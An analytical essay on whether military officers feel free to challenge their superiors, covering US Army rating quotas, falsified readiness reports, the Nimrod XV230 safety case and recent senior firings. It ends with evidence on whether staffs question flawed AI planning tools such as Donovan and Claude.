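The effect of losing one top rating depends on how many the officer has. Going from five to four changed the selection rate by less than two percentage points, while going from three to two changed it by 56 points in 2015 and 68 in 2016. Some of that larger gap probably has other causes, since officers with three top ratings may also have had warmer comments and harder jobs. But a board has only a few minutes per file, so it has little else to base its decision on.

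These rates are a decade old, and the gap must change with the number of places. Evans and colleagues put the overall promotion rate at over 91 percent in 2006 and 60.2 percent in 2016. The Army's target for normal times was 70 percent, according to Army Times' *Major select rates returning to normal* (2015). At 70 percent, a board would promote officers further down the list, and an officer with two top ratings would have a better chance than the table shows.

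A strong file can now also bring an earlier promotion. *MILPER Number 26-116* (2026), the Army's announcement of its next lieutenant colonel board, says that boards may be authorised to move officers of particular merit up the promotion list.

British officers face a similar conflict of interest. The British forces have long used a joint appraisal report, in which the immediate superior writes about performance and a more senior officer adds a view of the person's potential. Promotion boards compare these reports. The British Army's guide to constructive challenge forbids superiors to sideline someone for objecting, but it would be hard to prove that a slightly less favorable report was sidelining. The Gurkha soldiers who stayed quiet in front of the commander who wrote their reports had good reason to, even without an American-style cap.

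### Why a small risk can be enough

Suppose the engineer has two top ratings, expects a third this year, and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that objecting to the bridge plan will prevent it. Using the 2015 figures, objecting lowers the engineer's chance of promotion by 2.8 percentage points, a twentieth of the 56-point gap. If a more generous board narrowed the gap to 40 points, the reduction would be 2 points. The 40-point figure is an assumption, since the Army doesn't seem to have published newer figures of this kind.

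The engineer's share of the benefit may be even smaller than this loss. If promotion is worth $500,000 to the engineer in later pay and pension, a 2.8-point drop in the chance of promotion costs the engineer about $14,000. If the objection has a one-in-ten chance of saving the brigade $10 million in lost equipment, it is worth $1 million on average, or $250 per person when shared equally among 4,000 soldiers. The brigade as a whole should want the engineer to speak, but an engineer who thought only about personal gain would stay quiet.

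Real officers care about more than this. The engineer may be crossing that bridge too, and most people would give up far more than $14,000 to save a friend's life. The calculation is more realistic for an exercise or a budget meeting, where a bad decision wastes time and money but kills nobody. Unfortunately, officers spend most of their careers in such settings, so they learn there whether objecting is worthwhile.

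The same table can also reward frankness. If a sharp objection moves the engineer from fifth place to fourth in the colonel's ranking, the engineer gains as much as an offended colonel could have taken away. The rating system magnifies the colonel's preferences, whatever they are. An engineer who has worked for the colonel for a year may have a fair idea how the colonel will take an objection, but one who arrived last month has to guess.

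The stakes also differ between officers in the same meeting. A major with four or five top ratings risks little by annoying a colonel once, and a major with almost no chance of promotion also has little to lose. If careerism causes much of the silence, the officers in between should be the most reluctant to speak, since they are good enough to be promoted but not certain of it.

Chance makes it harder for officers to tell from their ratings whether objecting hurt them. In Evans's simulation, about 20 percent of officers received fewer top ratings than their performance deserved, although the simulated raters considered only performance and seniority. Cutting the average group from fifteen officers to five increased the number of wrongly rated officers by about 60 percent. So an engineer who objects in March and is rated "Highly Qualified" in June may have been unlucky, or may have been fifth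 best. But the engineer will remember the objection and will probably tell other majors about it.

The timing of an objection may matter too. Evans and Robinson warn that raters tend to give too much weight to dramatic moments and recent events. An argument in the last month of the rating period could therefore count for more with the colonel than one from many months earlier.

### Who gets promoted

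Critics have long argued that the system favours agreeable people. Small Wars Journal's *Loss of Confidence* describes how Douglas Macgregor, an Army officer known for tactical skill and a gruff manner, argued that evaluation reports measured how well officers got along with their superiors, and that senior officers punished candid criticism from below. The article also cites a study by Kane that found officers had little confidence in the Army's ability to promote its best people. This finding matters because officers act on what they believe about the system, but it doesn't show that frankness held anyone back.

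In *Changing Minds in the Army* (2013), Gerras and Wong found that students at the Army War College, who are mostly senior officers, scored lower on openness than the general US population. People who score low on this personality trait prefer the familiar to the new. Evans and Robinson, who report this result, suggest that raters with low openness may mark down officers who are unlike themselves.

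This is weak evidence that promotion boards weed out dissenters. An officer who dislikes novelty can still tell the colonel bluntly that the old way of crossing a river was better. Comparing senior officers with civilians also doesn't show when the difference arose. Evans and Robinson cite other research suggesting that some of it arises before officers ever face a promotion board. Cadets at the service academies scored lower on a measure of innovative thinking than students at comparable civilian universities, and cadets who quit after the first year scored higher than those who stayed.

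Resignations continue for years after that. Lieutenant General Stitt (2023) told Congress that about half of the Army's new second lieutenants have left by their tenth year, around the time they would compete for promotion to major. The main causes were resignation at the end of their required service, retirement and medical problems. If frank officers leave more often because they find the Army frustrating, the senior ranks will be more cautious even if every promotion board is fair.

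Spain, Mohundro and Banks (2015) studied selection more directly. Officers with significantly higher cognitive ability had 29 percent lower odds of early promotion to major, 18 percent lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel, and 32 percent lower odds of selection for battalion command. The differences in probability are smaller than the differences in odds. If an ordinary officer had a 30 percent chance of battalion command, for example, 32 percent lower odds would mean a chance of about 23 percent. That is still a large difference, and a bad one for an army that wants clever commanders.

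One explanation Evans and Robinson offer is that very able junior officers may be less "hypercompliant". This is plausible, but these officers could also have preferred teaching or technical work to command, or have been impatient with routine tasks that junior officers need to do well. Intelligent officers also aren't necessarily candid, since many intelligent people are good at working out what their superiors want to hear.

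In another study, Lyle and Smith found that having a high-quality mentor made early promotion to major 29 percent more likely. The mentors may have taught their juniors to be better officers, or may just have been better at describing them. Either way, an officer's prospects depended partly on whom they happened to work for.

### Selection and self-censorship

Majors might keep quiet for either of two reasons. The Army might promote fewer frank officers, so those who become majors are naturally cautious. Or majors might be as frank as anyone else but fear for their ratings. The studies of openness and intelligence are about the kind of people who advance, so they can support only the first explanation. None of them measured how often anyone objected.

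Self-censorship doesn't require actual punishment. A colonel might welcome every objection, and an engineer might still stay quiet because of a story about another colonel punishing dissent. One can detect self-censorship by checking whether the same people speak more freely when their careers are no longer at stake. Gary Allen's Gurkhas spoke more freely once they could post anonymously, though concern about promotion may not have been the only reason.

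The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the Army is promoting the wrong people, it needs to change what promotion boards look at, and the effects will take years to reach the senior ranks. If people are censoring themselves, a single colonel can start to fix the problem right away by changing the bridge plan after an objection and publicly thanking the engineer who raised it.

The evaluation and promotion system arguably treats frank officers better than its critics think. Stitt told Congress that keeping and advancing the best qualified people is central to how the Army manages its officers. Superiors also judge colonels by results, which gives a colonel a selfish reason to value an engineer who spots a collapsed bridge. A major's file usually includes reports from more than one senior rater. An officer who impressed several colonels is probably good at the job, since flattery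 that pleases one may irritate another.

The promotion table gives this view some support. Even in bad years, a major with five reports who missed the top rating twice still had roughly a three-in-four chance of promotion, so one lower rating from an offended colonel didn't have to end a career.

This shows that the system can tolerate some frankness, but it is a weaker argument for officers near the line. It also depends on colonels recognising a good objection. A colonel who drops the bridge plan never sees the disaster it would have caused, and may remember only an unpleasant meeting. A colonel who rejects the objection and gets the brigade across by luck may conclude that the engineer was too cautious. The engineer gets clear credit only if the colonel ignores the warning and the plan fails, and the colonel may then especially dislike being reminded of it.

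### The Command Assessment Program

The Army's most ambitious attempt to look beyond superiors' reports was the Command Assessment Program, which it began piloting in 2019 to help choose battalion commanders. *The Army's NFL Combine* (Spain, 2020) describes how the Army took the highest-rated officers from its ordinary command board and gave each of them four days of assessments, including tests of writing, speaking and fitness. The Army also collected anonymous opinions from their peers and subordinates, which promotion boards don't normally see.

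The assessments could change the ranking of candidates a great deal. Task & Purpose reports that one officer ranked last of 30 candidates on the board's list and first in the assessment. A former officer who took part in three rounds said the anonymous reviews often exposed bullies, and that it was easy to tell one person with a grudge from many people describing the same extreme behaviour.

Exposing bullies should help candor, because a bully can please superiors for years while frightening everyone below. But the Army invited only officers who had already done well on the ordinary board, so a major who had lost two top ratings by objecting might never have been invited. The programme also chose commanders and did not decide promotions, so it left the engineer's annual report unchanged. Reports that it caught bullies or reversed rankings do not show that the new commanders heard more objections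 than the old ones did.

Opinions from subordinates and peers can also mislead. A captain may resent a commander for insisting on hard training, and peers may be competing for the same jobs. Anonymity helps people be honest about a bully, but it also protects anyone who exaggerates. Combining many opinions from a whole career, as the Army tried to do, reduces this problem.

The programme grew to assess nearly 2,000 candidates in a cycle of about six weeks, according to the U.S. Army's *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date*. In 2024 the Army relieved General Charles Hamilton, the head of Army Materiel Command, after an investigation found that he had tried to get around the programme to help a subordinate win a battalion command.

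On 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Army made the programme permanent. The new Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, withdrew that status in August and put the programme under review, and by 2 September the Army had cancelled it, as Army Times' *Army cancels Biden era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias* (2025) reported. According to Task & Purpose, officials linked the decision to a wider Pentagon review of evaluations and promotions but would not explain further. The Army went back to boards that rely on reports by superiors, and said that earlier assessment results would not count. The Army chief of staff approved the next ranked list of colonels and lieutenant colonels for command on 12 January 2026, according to *MILPER Number 26-009* (2026).

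A commander can recover some of what the Army gave up. Evans and Robinson describe a battalion commander who asked four senior people in the unit to rank its six company commanders. One of the four, who co-wrote the paper, ranked them in exactly the opposite order from the operations officer. A commander who had asked only one of the four would have been much too confident in the ranking. Colonels can also use their few lines in the report to record a useful objection, such as that the engineer "told me my plan would fail, and was right". A promotion board would learn more from that than from another sentence about outstanding potential.

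### Hegseth and the zero-defect culture

In a zero-defect culture, a single mistake can end a career. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked this culture in a speech to several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2025. He argued that officers who prize a spotless record avoid the risks that war requires, and he ordered changes so that minor, honest mistakes would not stay on people's records forever. General Milley had also wanted officers to be free to fail, with exceptions.

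A commander's fear of failure can also discourage subordinates from objecting. If one failure can end a colonel's career, an engineer's written warning about the bridge is dangerous to the colonel, because if the bridge fails, the warning will prove that someone knew of the risk. A colonel whose career could survive an honest failure would have less reason to dread the warning. So Hegseth's argument, if commanders believed it, might make them more willing to hear objections.

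His changes to records would help the engineer much less, because they concern adverse information, such as a reprimand for a minor offence. A "Highly Qualified" rating isn't adverse information, so it stays in the file, and it can be enough to stop a promotion.

Hegseth also used the speech to attack anonymous complaints, which he thought people were using to ruin good leaders. Malicious complaints can do that, but an officer who fears a commander's rating may be willing to report that commander only anonymously. A few weeks earlier, the Army had also cancelled its main system for collecting anonymous opinions about future commanders. Together, the two policies give commanders more protection from their subordinates, who remain just as dependent on their commanders' ratings.

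In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Joint Warfighter Evaluation for Army colonels, Navy captains and others of that rank who are seeking their first star (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*). Even if it turns out to reward independent judgment, it comes very late in an officer's career. By then an Army officer has spent around twenty years earning top ratings from superiors, and those who missed too many of those ratings will not have reached the rank required to take it.

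## Do officers speak up in practice?

Nobody seems to have counted how often officers tell a commander that a plan is wrong. The best-known American study examines a related problem, the false reports that officers send their superiors about training and paperwork. The Army's surveys are more encouraging, and about three quarters of soldiers agree that they can decide how best to do their jobs. Neither source measures candor directly. Officers also tell stories about generals who suffered for speaking up, but these are often less clear-cut than they sound.

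### False reports and impossible demands

A 2002 study at the Army War College found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training a year from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. Ten years later the Army's inspector general checked 16 locations and found none where companies could complete everything required of them in the cycle leading up to deployment. Reports going up the chain nevertheless showed nearly full compliance.

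For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras held discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians. The officers included captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at the War College. Participants tended to deny dishonesty at first, but after about twenty minutes someone would mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and examples would follow. In one squad, the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that all nine members had a certificate. A captain had reported for months that 90 percent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. In a war zone, one headquarters met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault prevention training by calling the platoons to the radio and telling them not to touch girls.

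Most of the people receiving these reports knew they were unreliable. Pentagon staff officers told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust the compliance data, and one admitted having submitted bad data earlier while in a unit.

This is closer to the engineer's problem than it looks, because a company commander who reports 86 percent is objecting that headquarters' demands don't fit into the year. A commander who reports 100 percent withholds that objection, so headquarters has no reason to drop anything and adds the next requirement on top. Officers explained that nobody broke the cycle because a commander who admits to 85 percent when every other company reports 100 looks like the failure. One compared colleagues to vultures waiting for someone to tell the truth. That fear is reasonable when there are so few top ratings. But Wong and Gerras heard a simpler excuse underlying all the others,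 that the requirement was stupid and didn't deserve an honest answer.

An engineer who signs for a course that nobody took may still be honest about a bridge's load test. One officer said that when a unit reports enemy contact or calls for a casualty evacuation, the reports are timely and accurate because everyone knows what they are for.

But each officer draws that line alone. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. One captain falsified a report on how far a lieutenant had been standing from a bomb, to keep the lieutenant from being evacuated while the unit was handing over to its replacement. The captain believed soldiers would die without a leader, and may have been right, but the doctors lost information they needed to judge the lieutenant's brain injury. A colonel described ratings of allied local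 forces that went down when a new American unit arrived and up again when it was about to leave. The ratings partly reflected the American rotation schedule, so they would mislead any general who used them to measure progress.

The study can't show how common this is, because Wong and Gerras published no counts and didn't choose officers at random, and people trading stories in a group may encourage one another. Their conclusion that Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties is too strong if it means all officers, but it is hard to dismiss as a description of a habit that officers at five separate sites recognised. A War College study in 1970 had already found inaccurate reporting "rampant" at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general. No study of comparable depth seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether things have improved.

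### What soldiers tell the Army's surveys

The Center for Army Leadership has asked soldiers about their leaders since 2005 in a survey known as CASAL. In *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)*, Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 20,015 soldiers, from sergeants to colonels, collected in late 2015. The center's benchmark is 67 percent favourable answers.

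| What soldiers reported in 2015 | Share |
|---|---|
| Favourable level of trust among members of the unit (active Army only) | 83% |
| Immediate superior is effective at the principles of mission command | 71–78%, depending on the principle |
| They can determine the best way to do their duties | 76% |
| They may learn from honest mistakes | 75% |
| Superior has developed them by staying approachable for input and questions | 61% |
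| Superior has developed them by involving them in a decision or in planning | 56% |

The figures for freedom to act are above the benchmark, and those for being consulted are below it. This matches U.S. Army doctrine, which discusses initiative much more than disagreement. But the figures are limited evidence about speaking up, because none of these questions covers whether a soldier has kept quiet about a bad plan. The two lowest figures also come from questions about how superiors develop their subordinates, and a soldier with a very approachable boss might not think of that as development.

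Across ten years of surveys, people of higher rank and longer service saw leadership more favourably. Majors and above, and senior sergeants, were also more likely than their juniors to feel that the organisation's leaders trusted them. This difference by rank may matter more for the colonel at the river, because a colonel can sincerely believe that everyone in the headquarters feels free to speak when the captains there don't believe it.

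In the 2010 edition, about a quarter of respondents thought that leaders held honest mistakes against them, and nearly a third saw a zero-defect mentality, according to the U.S. Army's *Survey suggests Army focus on improving leader development*. In 2015, 75 percent said they could learn from mistakes. The 2010 question was worded more negatively, and the two results are consistent with no change.

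They also share a weakness, because the soldiers who replied may differ from those who didn't. Hinds and Steele, who worked on the survey, give a response rate of 16.1 percent for 2010. Of every hundred soldiers invited, then, about sixteen answered, and about four of those complained that mistakes counted against people. The 2015 edition's margin of error of 2.5 points accounts only for chance in who was invited, not for who chose to reply. Soldiers who think speaking up is pointless seem especially likely to ignore a questionnaire about it, though angry soldiers may be especially keen to fill one in.

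Soldiers may also not know, or not say, how much a boss affects them. *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (Army Times, 2023) reports Colonel Everett Spain's finding that battalion commanders strongly influence whether lieutenants stay in the Army. It contrasts this with an Army career survey in which leadership wasn't among the top five reasons people gave for why they would leave, and family concerns came first. However, 89.1 percent of those invited to take the survey didn't respond.

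The Army repeated the 2015 survey in 2016. The Center for Army Leadership's *CASAL Survey of Army Leadership Civilian Findings 2016* (2017) covers the Army's civilian staff, and a companion report covers soldiers. Moshier's *Center for Army Profession Annual Survey of Army Leadership* announced another edition to reservists. The Army ran it from 24 October to 24 November 2022 but doesn't seem to have released the results. The public figures on trust and freedom to act are therefore about ten years old.

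### The unpublished British review

The British Army examined the question more directly in a 2022 review by its Inspectorate, *Evolving the Challenge Culture within the Army*. The Army doesn't appear to have published the review, apart from one sentence quoted in its Followership Note. In that sentence, the Army Inspector observed that a challenge culture can seem "an anathema to us in a highly hierarchical organisation" but can also improve decisions. So the Army's inspectors saw a conflict between rank and challenge a year before the Note made challenge a duty. The Army hasn't made public how many soldiers they spoke to or what those soldiers said.

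That is not unusual. According to Byline Times' *Secret Report Reveals British Army’s Culture of Harassment and Hostility Towards Women* (2025), Professor Anthony King's cultural audit of the Army, also from 2022, became public only after a freedom of information request. The reported findings concern the treatment of women, not staff officers who doubt a plan.

Defence ministers commissioned a more recent review of whistleblowing across the British forces. Forces News' *Pick up the phone* reports that the review found inconsistent confidence in reporting wrongdoing, and that people's willingness to speak depended less on policies and official routes than on culture, trust and how leaders behaved. Reporting wrongdoing is different from criticising a plan for a river crossing, but if a hotline can't make up for a leader whom people distrust, a page of advice on constructive challenge probably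 can't either.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan when leaking fuel met an exposed pipe carrying very hot air. The crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling. All fourteen people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

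Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, spent nearly two years investigating why nobody had dealt with the danger beforehand. An early warning came in a 1998 document, which described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, including keeping old aircraft flying, and urged close attention to safety. The Independent reported that these concerns were ignored. However, the warning was general and contained nothing about the pipe.

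A much better chance came with the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence project team managed the work and finished it, and the company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, traced what each of them did with the fire hazard:

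- BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, including the one involving the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004 its representatives gave the impression that the job was done, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.
- QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed, who had not read the reports and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ then supported signing the work off.
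- The ministry's team accepted the work, dealt with the leftover hazards itself, and classed the risk of a catastrophic fire as tolerable.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the loss. He called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). He thought it was undermined by a widespread assumption among the people checking the Nimrod that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

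The silence in this case had little to do with courage, because QinetiQ's representative was there to find fault and did not need to defy a superior to do it. An adviser who hasn't read the documents is worse than no adviser, since the ministry's team could take the lack of objections as a sign that an independent expert was satisfied. A colonel makes the same mistake when he assumes that an engineer who says nothing agrees with him.

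BAE's conduct is closer to the false reports in the American study, because people who knew the work was incomplete let the customer believe it was finished. The case does not include an engineer who warned about that particular pipe and was overruled, so it is poor evidence that superiors punish people who speak up.

Inquiries also start from a disaster and work backwards. Every big organisation ignores some warnings without a disaster following. To know how much more dangerous the Nimrod's safety case was than an ordinary one, somebody would have to examine aircraft that never crashed just as closely, and nobody commissions two-year inquiries into those.

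### Rebukes in Iraq, and objections that leave no trace

Andrew Milburn, who argued in 2010 for a duty to disobey immoral orders, later commanded a special operations task force in northern Iraq. *Losing Small Wars* (Milburn, 2021) describes what happened there when people acted without asking. On 17 December 2015, Islamic State fighters broke through Kurdish lines near Mosul. A Canadian sergeant working with the Kurds organized a counterattack, and by late the next morning the Kurds had retaken their positions. The American general who controlled coalition fire in the area then sternly warned the Canadian commander and said that an American would have faced disciplinary action.

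Three months later Milburn was on the radio to the same general. Islamic State mortars were hitting Kurdish troops, Milburn had an observation post less than 500 metres away, and his own mortars were firing back. The general told him that he had no authority to fire unless Americans were under fire. Milburn replied that one correction to the enemy's aim would put Americans under fire, but the general ordered him to stop.

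Milburn objected immediately and gave a reason, but he lost the dispute. This is only his side of it, and the general may have wanted tight control because a badly aimed mortar round could kill civilians or Kurds. Milburn describes the general as a capable officer with a spotless reputation, and blames an institution that prefers procedure to judgment. Nigel Aylwin-Foster, a British brigadier who had served in Iraq, also saw a problem. He wrote in the U.S. Army's own journal that American commanders there "rarely if ever questioned authority". An American colonel responded by calling him "an insufferable British snob", though the journal deserves some credit for printing the criticism.

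Most accounts like these come from people who were overruled or rebuked. An engineer who quietly persuades the colonel to use the ford has no grievance to write an article about. A historian who later read the order would see only the choice of the ford and credit it to the colonel. Even the remark that corrected a plan to fire through a large hill is known only because Pitts, the company commander who made it, later wrote about planning. This bias makes officers look more timid, and their commanders more hostile, than they are, though nobody knows by how much.

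### General Shinseki's estimate

The standard American story about candor hurting an officer's career is that of General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff. On 25 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion of Iraq, Senator Carl Levin asked him how many troops an occupation would need. Shinseki estimated "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told another committee that such figures were "wildly off the mark". Shinseki retired that June.

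Shinseki had served the full four-year term when he left, and chiefs of staff seldom serve longer. That is the official explanation for his departure, whereas in the popular version the Bush administration fired him for telling the truth.

The dates favour the official explanation. In April 2002, ten months before the hearing, newspapers were already reporting that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had chosen Shinseki's successor. The early leak weakened Shinseki, and may well have been meant to, because he and Rumsfeld had been at odds over the future of the Army. But the Iraq estimate came later, so it can't have caused the choice of successor or the leak. After the estimate, a civilian superior publicly rebuked Shinseki. It is plausible but unproven that the rebuke made other generals more careful about what they told Congress.

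In November 2006, General John Abizaid, who then commanded American forces in the Middle East, told senators that Shinseki had been right about the need for more troops immediately after the invasion. Whether a larger force would have prevented the insurgency is still disputed.

The popular version of Shinseki's departure may still keep a major quiet, even though the dates count against it.

### The removals since February 2025

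On 21 February 2025 President Trump fired General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same evening Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was replacing the head of the Navy, the deputy head of the Air Force and the services' top lawyers. More removals followed. A president may replace officers in such posts without giving a reason, so the lack of one proves nothing, but it leaves everyone else to guess why the officers were removed.

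| Officer | Official reason | Reason that critics or reporters inferred | Not proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs (February 2025) | None given | Support for diversity programmes, which Hegseth had attacked before taking office | That Brown's military advice played any part |
| The services' top lawyers (February 2025) | Hegseth said they were not well suited to the job and that he didn't want "roadblocks" | They might have objected to legally doubtful orders | That they had blocked any particular order |
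| General Timothy Haugh, director of the National Security Agency (April 2025) | None given | The activist Laura Loomer had called him disloyal | That Loomer's complaint decided it, or that he had delivered unwelcome intelligence |
| Colonel Susannah Meyers, commander of a base in Greenland (April 2025) | Loss of confidence in her ability to lead | An email distancing the base from remarks by Vice President Vance | Little, since a Pentagon spokesman publicly linked the two |
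| Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (August 2025) | Loss of confidence | His agency's early assessment of the strikes on Iran | That the assessment, and not the leak of it or something else, was the cause |

Meyers is the clearest case of an officer losing a post over something they said or wrote, but her email was about politics and went to the people on her base, not to her superior. Even the Marine Corps rule that makes frank advice a duty wouldn't have covered it.

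The removal of the lawyers may matter more to ordinary officers. A captain who doubts that an order is lawful is supposed to be able to ask a military lawyer. If that lawyer has heard Defense Secretary Hegseth complain about roadblocks, the captain may get a more cautious answer, or at least wonder whether it is one. Hegseth's defenders could fairly reply that some lawyers had made commanders too timid, and that bad legal objections also get people killed. No public evidence shows how legal advice has changed since.

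Kruse's case is the most relevant to how superiors respond to unwelcome judgments. On 22 June 2025 American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they had been "obliterated". Within days journalists obtained a preliminary assessment by Kruse's agency, which estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The agency's analysts had marked the assessment as low confidence, and the director of the CIA soon said that newer intelligence indicated the damage would take years to repair. Hegseth fired Kruse two months after the strikes. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

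The director may have been removed because of the assessment's findings. The timing fits, and officials cited only a loss of confidence. But the White House was also furious about the leak, and a director can be removed over an agency's security even if nobody objects to its analysis. Nobody has produced a document or witness that settles the question. The analysts who write the next early damage assessment will have to decide how plainly to state their findings, knowing that the director was removed after the last one but not why.

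## Do military staffs question what AI planning tools recommend?

Staffs sometimes question AI recommendations, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do so in a working headquarters. In a U.S. Army War College game in 2025, a player defended an AI-written plan after the team had found that it couldn't work. By contrast, planners in Japan and at Fort Polk, Louisiana, threw out or corrected much of what their tools produced. Experiments suggest that cadets, soldiers and security professionals are warier of algorithms than critics of military AI often assume. But no published experiment seems to test what a staff does when its commander has already backed an AI recommendation.

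An engineer who receives a faulty AI-generated bridge plan has to notice the fault and then say so. Worry about the colonel's evaluation report affects only whether the engineer speaks up. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, can keep the engineer from doing either. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's correct advice.

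### "The machine said it was okay"

On 18 July 2025, officers on a War College course for regional Army headquarters played a war game set in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that could use Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. After trouble in an earlier game, the organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

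Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised this made it unworkable. One of them deferred to the tool anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, nearly lost the game.

Part of the trouble was anchoring, in which the first proposal people see influences their later thinking. A colonel's early remark about a bridge can anchor a staff just as firmly, so we may learn little about machines in particular from the lost half hour. The player's remark is more revealing, because by then the team knew what was wrong. The player gave no reason to think the plan would work and said only that something else had approved it. Officers sometimes use "the boss likes it" in the same way, but the boss may have a reason and can explain it, whereas Donovan's plan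 had left the resources out.

This was one remark by one player, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also describe a group that didn't defer to the tool. On 1 July, students on the Army's basic course for strategists used Donovan in an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack and settled on a policy far less aggressive than its first recommendation. But the students didn't bring up Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't include it either. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, but the lead facilitator thought they should have considered it. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the omission to the way language models work, though the students missed it too.

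*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong game in late May 2025 in which Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and lost track of earlier exchanges. Part of the problem was that the contract paid for licences but not for repairs. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, which Donovan used, so a tool bought today would probably make different mistakes. But the player's habit of treating a fluent answer as an approval could easily continue with a newer model.

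### Plans that look finished

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, reports having seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as "an acceptable stand-in for decision". Denzel used language models in real campaign planning. The team worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through the military's Maven Smart System, and also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers several companies' models.

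Denzel worries more that the plans are too balanced than that they contain factual errors. When asked for a campaign plan, the models produced tidy structures that gave every objective its share of attention. But a commander with too few troops has to decide which objective to give up, and nobody can find that decision in the data. Such a plan is harder to challenge than one that relies on a collapsed bridge, because the engineer can't point to a wrong fact. Anyone who objects has to say that the plan avoids a choice, which sounds like a criticism of the commander.

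The same planners also used the models to find weaknesses. U.S. Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy, often all at once. The models kept producing neat descriptions of the command's purpose, but each one subordinated one of these roles to another. Because new versions took so little effort, the planners could generate several and see where each failed. They then advised the commander to keep three separate roles instead of adopting a single description, and the commander agreed. This is probably the best published example of a staff questioning AI output, because the planners rejected all the models' answers and learned from how each one failed.

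They could do that only because they saw the alternatives. A January 2026 War on the Rocks article describes a "triage trap", in which an AI-assisted workflow narrows the options long before the commander knows there was a choice. In ordinary automation bias, the commander can see several plausible targets but gives the recommended one too much weight. If a tool drops the ford before anyone compares crossings, the engineer may never get a chance to argue for it. The article attributes the problem more to the institution than to the software, because doctrine, command climate and how the military evaluates people determine whether officers see using their judgment as a duty or a delay.

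The AI tools that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried at Fort Polk made more ordinary errors. They invented control measures, got travel times wrong, gave units the wrong names, and swapped phase lines, the map lines units use to coordinate their movement. According to the three captains' account for the Modern War Institute, section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. The brigade still worked fast, producing three complete orders in about 23 hours each and issuing a warning order within an hour of receiving its mission.

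The brigade's executive officer also had a tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. This is a clever way around some of the usual reasons for silence. A chatbot has no annual report that asking hard questions could damage, and an engineer may find it easier to answer a hard question about the bridge than to ask it.

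The captains were writing about their own brigade, and their account wouldn't include errors that nobody caught. The section chiefs also worked for Colonel Bell, who already doubted that language models could handle terrain, and it is easier to correct a machine when the commander expects it to be wrong.

### Fewer people, and less expertise

At the Army's Command and General Staff College, fourteen students did mission analysis in the usual way while two others used AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the agents ran on a Palantir platform with models equivalent to GPT-4.1. The larger group took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of four person-hours.

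The organisers scored the AI-assisted briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent when they excluded slides that depended on maps and other graphics. They thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The AI-assisted briefing lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the pair's instructions hadn't covered them properly.

Scoring the AI briefing on how closely it matches the students' work is a poor test of whether anyone questioned the AI. If the fourteen students wrongly assumed that a bridge was standing, the AI briefing would score higher by making the same assumption and lower by correcting it. But the experiment does show that much of the labour saving comes from using two people instead of fourteen, and the smaller group may not include anyone who knows about bridges.

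The article accepts that polished AI output could hide trade-offs that a human staff would bring out by arguing, and recommends that officers treat it with the same scepticism as any staff recommendation. That is good advice, but someone on the staff needs enough knowledge and time to follow it.

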